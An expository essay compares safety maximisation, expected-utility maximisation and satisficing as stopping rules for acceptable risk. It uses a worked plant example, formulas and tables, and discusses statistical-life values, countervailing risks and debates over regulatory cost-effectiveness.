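# Satisficing and Expected-Utility Maximisation as Rules for Acceptable Risk

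## Three rules for deciding when something is safe enough

Acceptable risk is the level of danger at which the people who run or regulate a hazardous activity may stop making it safer. The idea matters most for hazards such as nuclear plants, chemical works, dams and railways, where more spending can almost always reduce the danger a little but no amount can eliminate it. In *Acceptable risk*, Fischhoff (1982) put the policy question as "How safe is safe enough?" and observed that regulators typically left it unanswered, setting minimum requirements for building and operating a hazardous facility without specifying the level of safety they hoped to reach. The American nuclear regulator had only just departed from this practice by adopting explicit safety goals.

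Suppose an engineer proposes a second relief valve for a pressure tank, then a third, then a thicker wall, then moving the tank further from the canteen. Each measure reduces the risk and costs money, but the later ones usually reduce it less. At some point the owner wants to refuse, and needs a reason to stop there rather than earlier.

Under safety maximisation, a plant's owner must make the risk as low as possible and may not refuse a safety measure because of its cost or for the sake of any other aim. Under expected-utility maximisation, the owner compares the cost of each measure with the harm it can be expected to prevent, and refuses the measure if the cost is greater. Under satisficing, the owner or the regulator sets a level of risk in advance, and the owner may refuse further measures once the plant meets it. Anyone choosing between these rules wants, among other things, a stopping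 rule, which determines when to end a search, an analysis or a series of improvements.

### Risk, acceptable risk and expected utility

"Risk" has several technical meanings, and the choice between them can determine the conclusion of an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five in wide use. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, such as lung cancer, or the cause of such an event, such as smoking. The oldest quantitative meaning is the probability of the unwanted event. A newer one multiplies that probability by the severity of the event, so that the "risk" of an accident is the number of deaths to expect on average. The Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report from 1975, brought this usage into risk analysis, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the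 decision-maker knows the probabilities.

Here risk means the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. The size of the harm is a separate figure. An example from the same entry shows why it helps to keep the two apart. Suppose one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The first gives 0.001 expected deaths and the second 0.0005, so anyone who defines risk as probability times harm has to call the second the smaller risk. Some people would still rather face the first, because they mind fifty deaths at once more than fifty deaths on separate occasions. They may be wrong, but it should take an argument, not a definition, to show that.

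An acceptable risk is one that nobody is obliged to reduce further. It need not be negligible, and the people exposed to it need not have agreed to it. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a guide written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses the term "acceptable-risk decisions". The term is helpful because a probability becomes acceptable when somebody applies a rule to it, and the same probability can be acceptable under one rule but not another.

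Expected utility is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, for an option A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

where P is the probability of the outcome if one chooses A, and U is its utility, a number for how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who thinks rain 60% likely. If she leaves her umbrella at home there are two possible outcomes: she gets wet, with a utility of 0, or she stays dry with her hands free, with a utility of 10. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it keeps her dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with a utility of 5. Since 5 is more than 4, she should take it.

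Her order of preference stays the same if getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free and dry 8. But leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it comes to 4, so the advice reverses. Applying this rule therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. In a safety decision, the decision-maker has to know how much worse a death is than a large bill, which in practice usually means putting a sum of money on preventing a death.

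Maximising this quantity is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers the theory's rivals. The entry lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these come up often in safety work. People disagree about whether lives and money can be measured on a common scale, and engineers often have only a rough idea of how likely a rare accident is.

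### Where satisficing came from, and what the word covers

To satisfice is to choose an option because it is good enough by a set standard, whether or not a better one exists. Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces the idea to a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree about the purpose of the programme, but they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to the economics Simon had learned, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each, but nobody could measure what a dollar of either produced. Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) took such limits as its theme, though by his own later account it described them mostly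 in the negative, as ways in which people fall short of omniscience. He began to supply a positive account in two later papers. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sorted outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and put the boundary at what psychologists called the aspiration level, the standard an option must meet. The second paper, in 1956, introduced the verb "satisfice".

Simon used "satisficing" to mean a way of ending a search. Someone who does not have all the options in front of her considers them as they turn up and takes the first that meets her aspiration level. She does this because she cannot work out what she would gain or lose by looking further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1957 remark that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize".

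Some philosophers also use "satisficing" for a standard of rational choice. They hold that a person may reasonably take a good-enough option even when they can see a better one that is no harder or more expensive to get. This claim is much bolder than Simon's, and his model does not depend on it. Simon's example was a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both very satisfactory, but a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next, and that a scale with only two values may be a good enough approximation to a finer one. He did not argue that the seller may turn down the extra $9,000.

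In discussions of safety, satisficing mostly means a limit on permitted risk. A regulator sets a maximum probability of harm, called a risk threshold, and requires every plant to keep within it. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* appeals to a similar intuition. Most people think it wrong to drive in a way that carries a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. If both judgements are right, the threshold lies somewhere between those probabilities. Applying a threshold need not involve any search. The closest parallel in Simon's 1955 paper is his comparison with linear programming, a mathematical planning method in which testing whether a plan is feasible is separate from finding the best one. For example, a planner checks that a mobilisation plan needs no more workers or steel than the country has. If a minimum pay-off is added to the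 conditions, a planner whose plan meets them all does not need to ask whether a better one exists.

An argument for satisficing in one of these senses may not support it in another. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), an essay on Simon's ideas and autobiography, gives the usual reason for settling for good enough, which is that gathering more information may cost more than the whole decision is worth. The essay concedes that this reasoning is obvious for choosing a restaurant, less obvious for choosing a university, and "perhaps flatly unpersuasive" where the outcome can decide life and death. That concern is reasonable when a plant owner stops looking for safety measures because the search is expensive. It hardly applies to a regulator who already knows the price and effect of every available measure and still requires only that the plant meet a fixed level. Search costs don't count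 for or against her rule, so she needs a different argument for it, perhaps about what each exposed person can claim or how easily an inspector can check a single number.

### A plant with 100 people

The difference between the rules is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine a plant that exposes 100 people to the danger of one kind of accident, which would kill all of them. The probability of an accident in any one year is

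p(x) = 0.001 × e^(−x)

where x is the total spent on safety, in millions of pounds, before the plant opens. With no spending the probability is 1 in 1,000 a year. The number e is about 2.718, so each further million divides whatever probability remains by about 2.7, and each further £2.3 million divides it by ten. The first million brings the yearly probability down from 0.001 to about 0.00037, and the second brings it down to about 0.00014. Every million removes the same proportion, about 63%, of a smaller and smaller remainder.

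The plant runs for 50 years. Its owner values preventing one death at £2 million (economists call this the value of a statistical life) and does not discount, so a death in the fiftieth year counts as much as one in the first. Utility here is money, with each death counted as a loss of £2 million.

A single year without safety spending is then a gamble with two outcomes. With probability 0.001 there is an accident and a loss of 100 × £2 million = £200 million; with probability 0.999 there is no accident and no loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × £200 million = £0.2 million a year, or £10 million over 50 years. That corresponds to five expected deaths. (Strictly, a plant whose accident has killed everyone cannot do so again. Counting only the first accident gives about £9.76 million, and the gap shrinks as the probability falls, so the simple product will do.)

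The case is simpler than a real plant. All 100 people run the same risk, and an accident would kill all of them, so p(x) is also each person's yearly chance of dying in one. This avoids the objection, raised by critics of expected utility, that the rule can distribute risk unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule requires putting the one person at very high risk, which many people find unfair.

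The owner also knows the formula for certain, which is a larger idealisation. The same entry points out that probabilities are clearly known only in textbook cases, such as dice assumed to be fair. Its example is three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. One fire or one maintenance mistake can disable all three, so the chance that they fail together can be higher than the one in a billion found by multiplying. Assuming such problems away probably favours expected utility. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do better when nobody can list everything that might happen.

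With those simplifications, and with a threshold of 1 in a million a year for the satisficer, the rules stop in very different places.

| Rule | Safety spending | Yearly accident probability | Expected deaths in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures, for comparison | £0 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Expected-utility maximisation | £2.30 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Satisficing, threshold of 1 in a million | £6.91 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005 |
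| Safety maximisation | No stopping point | Always falling, never zero | Always falling, never zero |

In this plant, the satisficer spends three times as much as the maximiser of expected utility and leaves a hundredth of the danger, even though "good enough" sounds laxer than "best". This difference is entirely due to the regulator's choice of threshold. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, both rules would have led to exactly the same spending, and at 1 in 1,000 the plant would have passed without any safety measures. Spending more than £6.91 million would also satisfy the current threshold, and the owner stops there only because it is the cheapest way to comply.

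## Why making something as safe as possible gives no point at which to stop

The owner of the plant with 100 people can stop spending at £2.30 million under expected-utility maximisation, and at £6.91 million under a threshold of 1 in a million. Safety maximisation never lets her stop. The argument for that result has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One option is safer than another if its risk is lower.
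2. For every risk the owner can attain, she can also attain a lower one.
3. The owner must choose the safest option, so she may not choose any option if a safer one is available.
4. Therefore she may not choose any option.

Suppose a plant's operator must make it as safe as possible but wants to stop spending on safety at £10 million. Spending £11 million would lower the risk further, so she may not stop there. The same reasoning rules out £11 million and every larger sum, so the rule, taken literally, forbids every way of running the plant.

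The first premise is a definition. The second is a claim about the world, and it may be false. The third is safety maximisation itself, and philosophers who study choices without a best option have proposed ways of weakening it. People who complain that "as safe as possible" has no stopping point do not always have the second premise in mind. They may be making any of four complaints, each of which needs its own evidence: that no safest option exists, that the safest option is an absurd extreme, that nobody could recognise the safest option on reaching it, or that the rule gives cost no weight.

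### Whether a safest option exists

Spending enough money can bring the plant's yearly accident probability, p(x) = 0.001 × e^(−x), as close to zero as anyone likes, but no amount makes it zero. The probability therefore has no minimum, and the second premise is true.

The same problem arises when the risk approaches a limit above zero. Suppose that half of all accidents had causes that no safety measure could affect. The risk would then fall towards 1 in 2,000 without reaching it, and the owner would always have a safer option than the one she had chosen.

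Real plants differ from the formula because their owners choose from limited lists of measures. If an engineer proposes six measures and the owner can accept or reject each one, there are 64 combinations, and at least one has a risk as low as any other. A limited budget also guarantees a minimum. An owner with £20 million and no way to borrow more minimises p(x) by spending all of it. At that level of spending, the formula gives a yearly probability of about 2 in a trillion, which is far too small to be a credible estimate for a real plant.

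Radiation protection comes closer to the rule of making something as safe as possible. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, so any dose above zero carries a risk that could be reduced further. In 2026 the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, proposed dropping its requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), citing "excessive subjectivity".

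For most hazards, then, the owner's actual list of options does include a safest one, even though a mathematical model of the choice has none. Engineers can add to the list next year, but that is a reason to doubt that the owner knows all her options, not a reason to think that no safest option exists.

### Whether the safest option is an extreme

Closing the plant reduces the probability of its accident to zero. If closure counts as an option, the second premise is false and safety maximisation clearly requires closure. The objection must then be that this requirement is unreasonable. British practice mostly excludes closure as an option. According to its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, could not reject a design and so stop an undertaking if the essence of the business depended on that design. HSE expects such cases to be rare,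 because a business can usually achieve its purpose in several ways.

The extremes are not obviously safest, either. People who lose one source of electricity will use another, and the replacement may be more dangerous. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this point in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. He argued that nuclear power should be compared with the other energy sources likely to be available within a decade at a price people would pay.

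Spending everything on safety has a similar problem. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) divided the American national income for 2014, $17.68 trillion, by that year's 135,928 deaths from unintentional injury, which gives about $130 million per death. They also estimated that every $75 million to $123 million of lost income causes one death, so devoting the whole national income to preventing accidents would kill more people than it saved. This surely understates the harm, because it applies a rate meant for small losses to the loss of everything, including food.

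### Whether anyone could recognise the safest option

A safest option may exist even if no one can tell when they have found it. Rittel and Webber (1973) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They divided problems into "tame" ones, which science can handle, and "wicked" ones, which include the problems of social policy. A planner trying to reduce street crime, unlike someone solving a chess problem, does not know when she has finished, because each attempted solution changes her understanding of the problem and the effects of any measure spread without limit into other parts of society. More work might always produce a better plan. According to Rittel and Webber, she stops for reasons outside the problem, when she has run out of time, money or patience, and then declares the plan good enough. That makes her a satisficer of a sort, though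 perhaps one who set her aspiration level only after her resources ran out.

This complaint applies to real plants, though not to the imaginary one, whose owner knows the formula. Engineers can calculate how far a relief valve will lower the pressure in a tank, but they cannot be sure they have thought of everything that might disable the valve. Wildavsky made the same point in his letter, observing that it is extremely expensive to prove that no harm will occur, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical accident after another. HSE deals with this by asking owners to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, which ends the search at a convenient point whether or not other dangers remain.

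This kind of ignorance affects the other rules too. An owner who maximises expected utility may have overlooked a cheap and effective valve, and one who satisfices may wrongly think her plant meets the threshold. But both can stop studying the plant because of the expense, whereas an owner who maximises safety cannot stop for that reason as long as further study has some chance of revealing a safer design.

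### Whether cost counts for anything

With money in millions of pounds, the owner who maximises expected utility is trying to make this sum as small as possible:

x + 10,000 × p(x)

The first term is what she spends. The second is the expected loss from accidents over 50 years, since an accident costs £200 million and 200 × 50 = 10,000. The safety maximiser drops the first term and tries to minimise p(x) alone, so nothing in her objective counts against spending more.

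The tenth million pounds spent on safety reduces the expected number of deaths over the plant's life by about 0.0004, at a cost of £2.6 billion for each death prevented. The maximiser of expected utility refuses to pay because she values preventing a death at £2 million. The satisficer refuses because the plant met its threshold about £2 million earlier in the spending. The safety maximiser has no reason to refuse, since the money still makes the plant very slightly safer.

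This example does not require an endless supply of safety measures. Even if the tenth million bought the last measure on a short and complete list, she would still have to buy it, and she would then stop only because there was nothing left to buy.

### Safety measures that create risks

Defenders of safety maximisation have a good reply to much of this. Safety measures carry their own risks, so a person who cares only about safety has a reason to refuse some of them. For example, builders can die while installing a protective wall. Broughel and Viscusi cite research on the extra airport security introduced after the September 2001 attacks. The added security made flying less convenient, so some travellers drove instead, and more of them died on the roads. A risk that a safety measure creates or increases is called a countervailing risk.

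Suppose that every £1 million of safety equipment at the plant adds 0.00001 to the yearly probability of an accident that kills all 100 people. Perhaps the equipment includes tanks of a gas that smothers fires and would also smother the staff if it leaked. For probabilities this small it is accurate enough to add the two risks together:

total risk = 0.001 × e^(−x) + 0.00001 × x

Total risk is lowest where the next pound spent would add as much risk as it removed. As spending rises, the first term falls at a rate of 0.001 × e^(−x) per million pounds, and the second rises at a constant 0.00001. The rates are equal when e^x = 100, which gives x = 4.61.

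| Safety spending | Original risk, per million per year | Countervailing risk, per million per year | Total risk, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| £2.30 million | 100 | 23 | 123 |
| £4.61 million | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| £6.91 million | 1 | 69 | 70 |
| £10 million | 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| £100 million | almost 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An owner who maximises safety would now stop at £4.61 million, and can find this figure without putting a price on life. Spending £100 million would leave the staff in as much danger as spending nothing. If the regulator's threshold of 1 in a million applies to total risk, the owner cannot meet it, because no amount of spending brings the total below 56 in a million.

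The reply depends on how the countervailing risk grows. Here it grows by the same amount with every million spent, while the benefit of each million shrinks. If each measure had instead created half as much risk as it removed, total risk would have kept falling towards 1 in 2,000 without ever reaching it, and the owner would again have had no safest option. Side effects therefore provide a stopping point only if the next measure would eventually create more risk than it removes.

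HSE's guidance gives the example of scaffold fans, platforms that jut out from a scaffold to catch falling objects before they hit passers-by. The scaffolders who put them up may fall, so the fans protect the public partly by transferring risk to scaffolders. HSE tells the builder to provide the fans and, as a separate duty, to make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. But if the risk to the scaffolders would still be greater than the risk to the public when both risks are properly controlled, the builder should leave the fans out.

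The guidance treats a transfer of risk differently when the hazard stays the same. An extractor that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours, and HSE then subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the workers' benefit. It makes no such subtraction for the fans. Apparently a builder should put up fans that endanger scaffolders almost as much as they protect the public, as long as the balance is slightly favourable and the cost is not excessive. A person minimising total risk would agree, but someone who asks who bears the risk might not.

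### Deaths caused by the cost of safety

Fans and extractors create risks directly, but Wildavsky argued that safety measures also create risks by costing money. People use money to buy better food, safer cars and medical care, so a rule that makes them poorer also makes them less safe. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that wealth and safety had risen together for a century, and asked why the American government was now "deliberately decreasing wealth in order to remove risk".

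If Wildavsky was right, every safety measure has a countervailing risk, including those with no physical side effects. His evidence was thin. In *Wealthier Is Healthier*, an essay of the same year against national health insurance, he pointed out that richer countries are healthier than poorer ones, and that the same is true of richer and poorer groups of Americans. He called it his "intuition" that economic growth would do more for health than the same money spent on medical care. He conceded that his case "cannot be proved", since nobody can recover the opportunities that a society has lost.

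Wildavsky's later book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), turned the argument into a general theory. He argued that safety and harm come from the same acts and objects, so policy should aim at "net benefit" and not at "no harm". In his review of the book, titled *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) agreed that policy should count both harms and benefits, but objected that Wildavsky added them up with little regard for who was harmed and who benefited. Short also thought that public health monitoring, which depends on active government, deserved some of the credit that Wildavsky gave to trial and error in markets.

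The decision analyst Ralph Keeney estimated how many deaths the cost of regulation would cause if the known association between low income and early death existed because low income shortens lives. According to Broughel and Viscusi, his estimate in *Mortality risks induced by economic expenditures* (1990) was one death for every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars. In *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (1997), he repeated the calculation with a national survey of mortality and estimated one death for every $5 million if everyone paid the same amount, and one for every $11.5 million if people paid in proportion to their income. At $5 million per death, a regulation costing $50 million for each life it saved would cause ten deaths for every one it prevented.

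Even by such figures, some regulations would prevent more deaths than they cause. Broughel and Viscusi report that Kuchler and colleagues applied Keeney's method in 1999 to a possible ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico. The ban would have prevented about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning, while the fishermen's lost income would have caused between 8 and 12.

The main objection arose as soon as officials tried to use the idea. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews American regulations, held up a workplace rule on air contaminants because a rough calculation suggested that the rule might lead to deaths. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, replied that researchers had found a correlation between income and mortality but had not shown that one caused the other. Illness can reduce income, and education may improve both income and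 health.

Later studies have strengthened this objection. In 2016, Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish lottery players, because a lottery makes some people richer at random, and found no evidence that wealth affected adult mortality. According to their abstract, as quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *We know that richer people live longer*, the results rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one sixth as large as the ordinary association between wealth and death would suggest. If the same were true of American incomes, Keeney's $5 million would become more than $30 million. That is a large assumption, because Sweden has a generous welfare state and the effect of losing money may not be the reverse of the effect of winning it. O'Donnell (2024), in *What we know, can know and need to know*, reviewed the research on rich countries and found no strong, consistent evidence that income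 affects adult health, though cash benefits for poor households did often improve the health of infants and children.

Mortality can even fall when an economy gets poorer. In *Lives Versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) compared American regions that the Great Recession hit to different degrees. They estimated that a rise in unemployment as large as the recession's reduced yearly mortality by 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. In an earlier version, released in 2024, they named lower air pollution as an important reason. The finding counts against the slogan that richer is safer, but it is less relevant to Keeney's question, because a regulation can raise household bills without closing the local factory that pollutes the air.

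The economist Kip Viscusi avoids the problem of correlation by working from theory. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (Viscusi, 1994) calculates the regulatory cost that leads to one death by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on their health. If the value is $10 million and the share is ten cents, a regulation that costs people $100 million cuts their spending on health by $10 million, roughly what they would have spent to prevent one death. The paper put the cost that leads to one death at between $30 million and $70 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raised the range to between $83.1 million and $133.8 million.

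The method assumes that people's spending on health prevents deaths at about the rate implied by the value they place on life. The lottery results give some reason to doubt this. Even so, the method is more plausible than Keeney's estimates. His figures were close to what people willingly pay to reduce their own risks, and Broughel and Viscusi point out that this would make most private spending on safety nearly useless. Very expensive safety measures probably cause deaths, particularly where poor families with children pay for them, but the price at which this happens is probably many times higher than Keeney thought.

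### What survives the reply

Countervailing risk means that a safest option does exist, at least wherever the harm from the next measure eventually exceeds its benefit. It also weakens the claim that the safest option must be an extreme. An owner with £20 million would now minimise risk by spending only £4.61 million. Closure is harder to rule out. The plant's total risk while it runs cannot fall below 56 in a million, so closing it is safer unless whatever replaces it would expose people to a greater risk.

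The safest option is even harder to recognise because it depends on how many deaths the spending itself causes. The plant's assumed countervailing risk amounts to one death for every £20 million spent, because 0.00001 × 100 people × 50 years is 0.05 deaths per £1 million. If the rate is instead one death per £5 million, which is Keeney's lower figure with pounds in place of dollars, expected deaths are fewest at a spending of £3.2 million. At one death per £100 million, which is near the middle of Broughel and Viscusi's range, they are fewest at £6.2 million. If spending causes no deaths, no level of spending minimises expected deaths. The owner now has a stopping point in principle, but to find it she must settle how many deaths spending causes, which economists have disputed since 1990.

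The complaint about cost still applies. Even with the countervailing risk included, the last £100,000 before the £4.61 million mark prevents only about 0.00026 deaths over the plant's life, or one death for every £390 million, yet safety maximisation requires the owner to spend it. Wildavsky and Keeney gave the safety maximiser a way to take account of money, but only insofar as losing it can kill people. If the £100,000 would otherwise have paid for a school library, the safety maximiser would count only the deaths the library would have prevented.

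## How expected-utility maximisation stops, and when it does not

People who maximise expected utility can stop reducing risk at some point, even though the word "maximise" can suggest otherwise, because the calculation includes the cost of safety as well as the risk.

### Spending until the next pound prevents a pound of loss

The owner of the imaginary plant wants to minimise her safety spending plus the expected loss from accidents, which in millions of pounds is

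x + 10e^(−x)

One more pound of spending adds a pound to the first term. It takes 10e^(−x) pounds off the second, which is £10 when she has spent nothing and less with every pound after that. She should keep spending while the next pound prevents more than a pound of loss, and stop when it prevents exactly a pound:

10e^(−x) = 1, so e^x = 10 and x = 2.30

| Already spent | Loss prevented by the next pound | Spending plus expected loss |
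|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10.00 | £10.00 million |
| £1 million | £3.68 | £4.68 million |
| £2 million | £1.35 | £3.35 million |
| £2.30 million | £1.00 | £3.30 million |
| £3 million | £0.50 | £3.50 million |
| £6.91 million | £0.01 | £6.92 million |

The formula for the plant makes the calculation easy, but the rule would limit her spending under almost any formula. Safety measures cannot save her more than the £10 million she stands to lose, so spending more than that always leaves her worse off than spending nothing. As long as the expected loss is finite, she should never spend more than that loss on safety.

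Looking only at the next pound can mislead the owner when safety can only be bought in large amounts. Suppose the only measure available is a £3 million wall that would prevent £8 million of expected loss, and an unfinished wall would prevent nothing. If she applied the test pound by pound, she would never start building. She has to compare the whole wall with no wall. The pound-by-pound test is reliable when each measure prevents less loss per pound than the one before, as in the imaginary plant.

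Suppose a regulator asks her to reduce the accident probability further, to 1 in a million a year. That costs another £4.61 million and lowers the expected deaths from 0.5 to 0.005, an average of £9.3 million for each of the 0.495 expected deaths prevented. The cost per death prevented rises from £2 million just past her stopping point to £200 million at the regulator's level. By Broughel and Viscusi's estimates, spending at £200 million per death prevented would cause more deaths than it prevented. She would choose the regulator's level only if she valued preventing a death at £200 million.

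### How much preventing a death is worth

Her stopping point therefore depends on the value of a statistical life. Five deaths are expected with no safety measures, so if that value is v million pounds, the expected loss is 5v million pounds and the best level of spending is the natural logarithm of 5v.

The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains the value of a statistical life with 100,000 people who would pay an average of $50 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $5 million. None of them has agreed to die for that sum, and most would presumably refuse. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, calls the figure the "value of a prevented fatality" and warns that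 it is not the value of a life. It also tells officials not to use the figure in emergencies or rescues, where a particular person is in danger.

Economists often infer the value from wages. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar job, the people who take it are accepting $10 million for each expected death. Similar jobs are hard to find, because dangerous work also differs in skill, comfort and place. Workers also may not know how dangerous a job is. The alternative is to survey people about what they would pay to reduce a risk. Surveys can cover any hazard, but respondents do not actually have to pay. Aldy and Viscusi (2025), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations*, prefer wages as evidence about sudden fatal injuries and think surveys may help with diseases such as cancer, where a long illness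 comes before death.

Official figures differ widely between countries. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* (updated November 2026) puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is the "human cost" of the lost life, and the rest is financial, such as lost output. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for the same year, up from $9.1 million in 2012. These figures come from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates with a table of yearly values.

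A value of a statistical life can be stated in recent prices but rest on old evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which it adjusts for inflation and rising incomes. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* traces that value to 22 studies in a book Viscusi published in 1992, and reports that the agency has added no new research since 1997.

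The plant's owner should spend £2.43 million under HSE's figure and £4.26 million under the American one, with pounds in place of dollars. The American figure is six times as high but raises her spending by only about three-quarters, because each further million buys much less safety than the last. At the American figure, going to 1 in a million would be better than stopping at £2.30 million, since £9.3 million per death is less than £14.2 million. But stopping at £4.26 million would be better than either, so comparing the average price with the value of a statistical life isn't enough to find the best level.

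If she gave preventing a death no value, she would spend nothing under the same formula. This is now an issue in American policy. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the EPA would stop putting a money value on health improvements when it set limits on air pollution. According to a law firm's briefing, Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the change is in the preamble to a routine rule on gas turbines. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* objects that lives saved and illnesses avoided are the most valuable benefits of such rules. Officials can still take into account a death they have not priced, but they can no longer use expected utility to work out how much spending is justified to prevent it. HM Treasury warns in its own guide that leaving risks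 to life out of an appraisal in effect values safety at zero.

### What a year of life has cost

A government that wants to save as many years of life as it can with a fixed sum should judge all its programmes by the cost of saving a year of life. Moving money to programmes that do so more cheaply saves more years for the same total. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared these costs. They collected published American analyses of 587 measures, from vaccination to the control of industrial poisons, and recalculated many of them to a common standard.

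The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money that saved one year of life through toxin control would have saved about 147 through medicine. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life. For comparison, Lord Livermore's parliamentary answer *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) gives the British Treasury's value for a year of life in full health as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices.

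In a follow-up study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated how many more years of life the same spending could save. According to Tengs's summary, published by NCPA, an American think tank, 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The best use of that money would have saved 1,230,000. Measured in lives, the gain would have been 60,200 a year. Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called this loss of life "statistical murder".

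In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling went back to the original analyses and found that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. The most expensive measure in the 1995 list, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life, had never even been proposed. Since no one was spending money on these measures, there was none to move to vaccination.

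Tengs replied that she and Graham had assumed that 20 of the 185 measures were not implemented at all, and that experts believed some firms had adopted toxin controls without being legally required to. That still left at least 59 environmental measures that no agency had required but that Tengs and Graham had treated as partly in force. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt such expensive controls. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), she added that 81 of the 90 measures came from legal provisions that were already obsolete when the studies appeared, and that counting only human lives leaves out the benefits of environmental rules for wildlife and ecosystems.

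This criticism leaves the comparison of prices mostly intact, and cheap medical measures may well have been underused, but it undermines the claim that regulators were wasting enough money on toxins to save 60,000 people. Later evidence about rules that did take effect also counts against that claim. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2017 report by the Office of Management and Budget on 26 air pollution rules that the EPA had adopted over a decade. Their estimated benefits were $181 billion to $665 billion, against costs of $42 billion to $50 billion. Totals like these can't show that each rule stopped at the right level, but if the estimates are roughly right, the rules as a group were well worth their cost.

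### When the loss is much larger

If an accident at the plant did a thousand times as much harm, the owner should spend only four times as much on preventing it. She should minimise x + 10,000e^(−x), which gives x = 9.21 and a yearly accident probability of 1 in 10 million.

This modest answer depends on how well the safety measures work. Suppose spending reduces the probability more slowly, so that

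p(x) = 0.001 / (1 + x)

The first million now halves the risk, but the next halving takes two million more, and the one after that takes four. To find the stopping point, she minimises x + 10/(1 + x). The next pound prevents a pound of expected loss when (1 + x)² = 10, so she should spend £2.16 million, slightly less than before. If the loss were a thousand times larger, (1 + x)² would equal 10,000 and she should spend £99 million.

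| Harm in one accident | Best spending if each million removes 63% of the risk | Best spending if risk falls as 1/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths, £200 million | £2.30 million | £2.16 million |
| A thousand times as much, £200 billion | £9.21 million | £99 million |
| 8 billion deaths, £16,000 trillion | £20.5 million | £28.3 billion |

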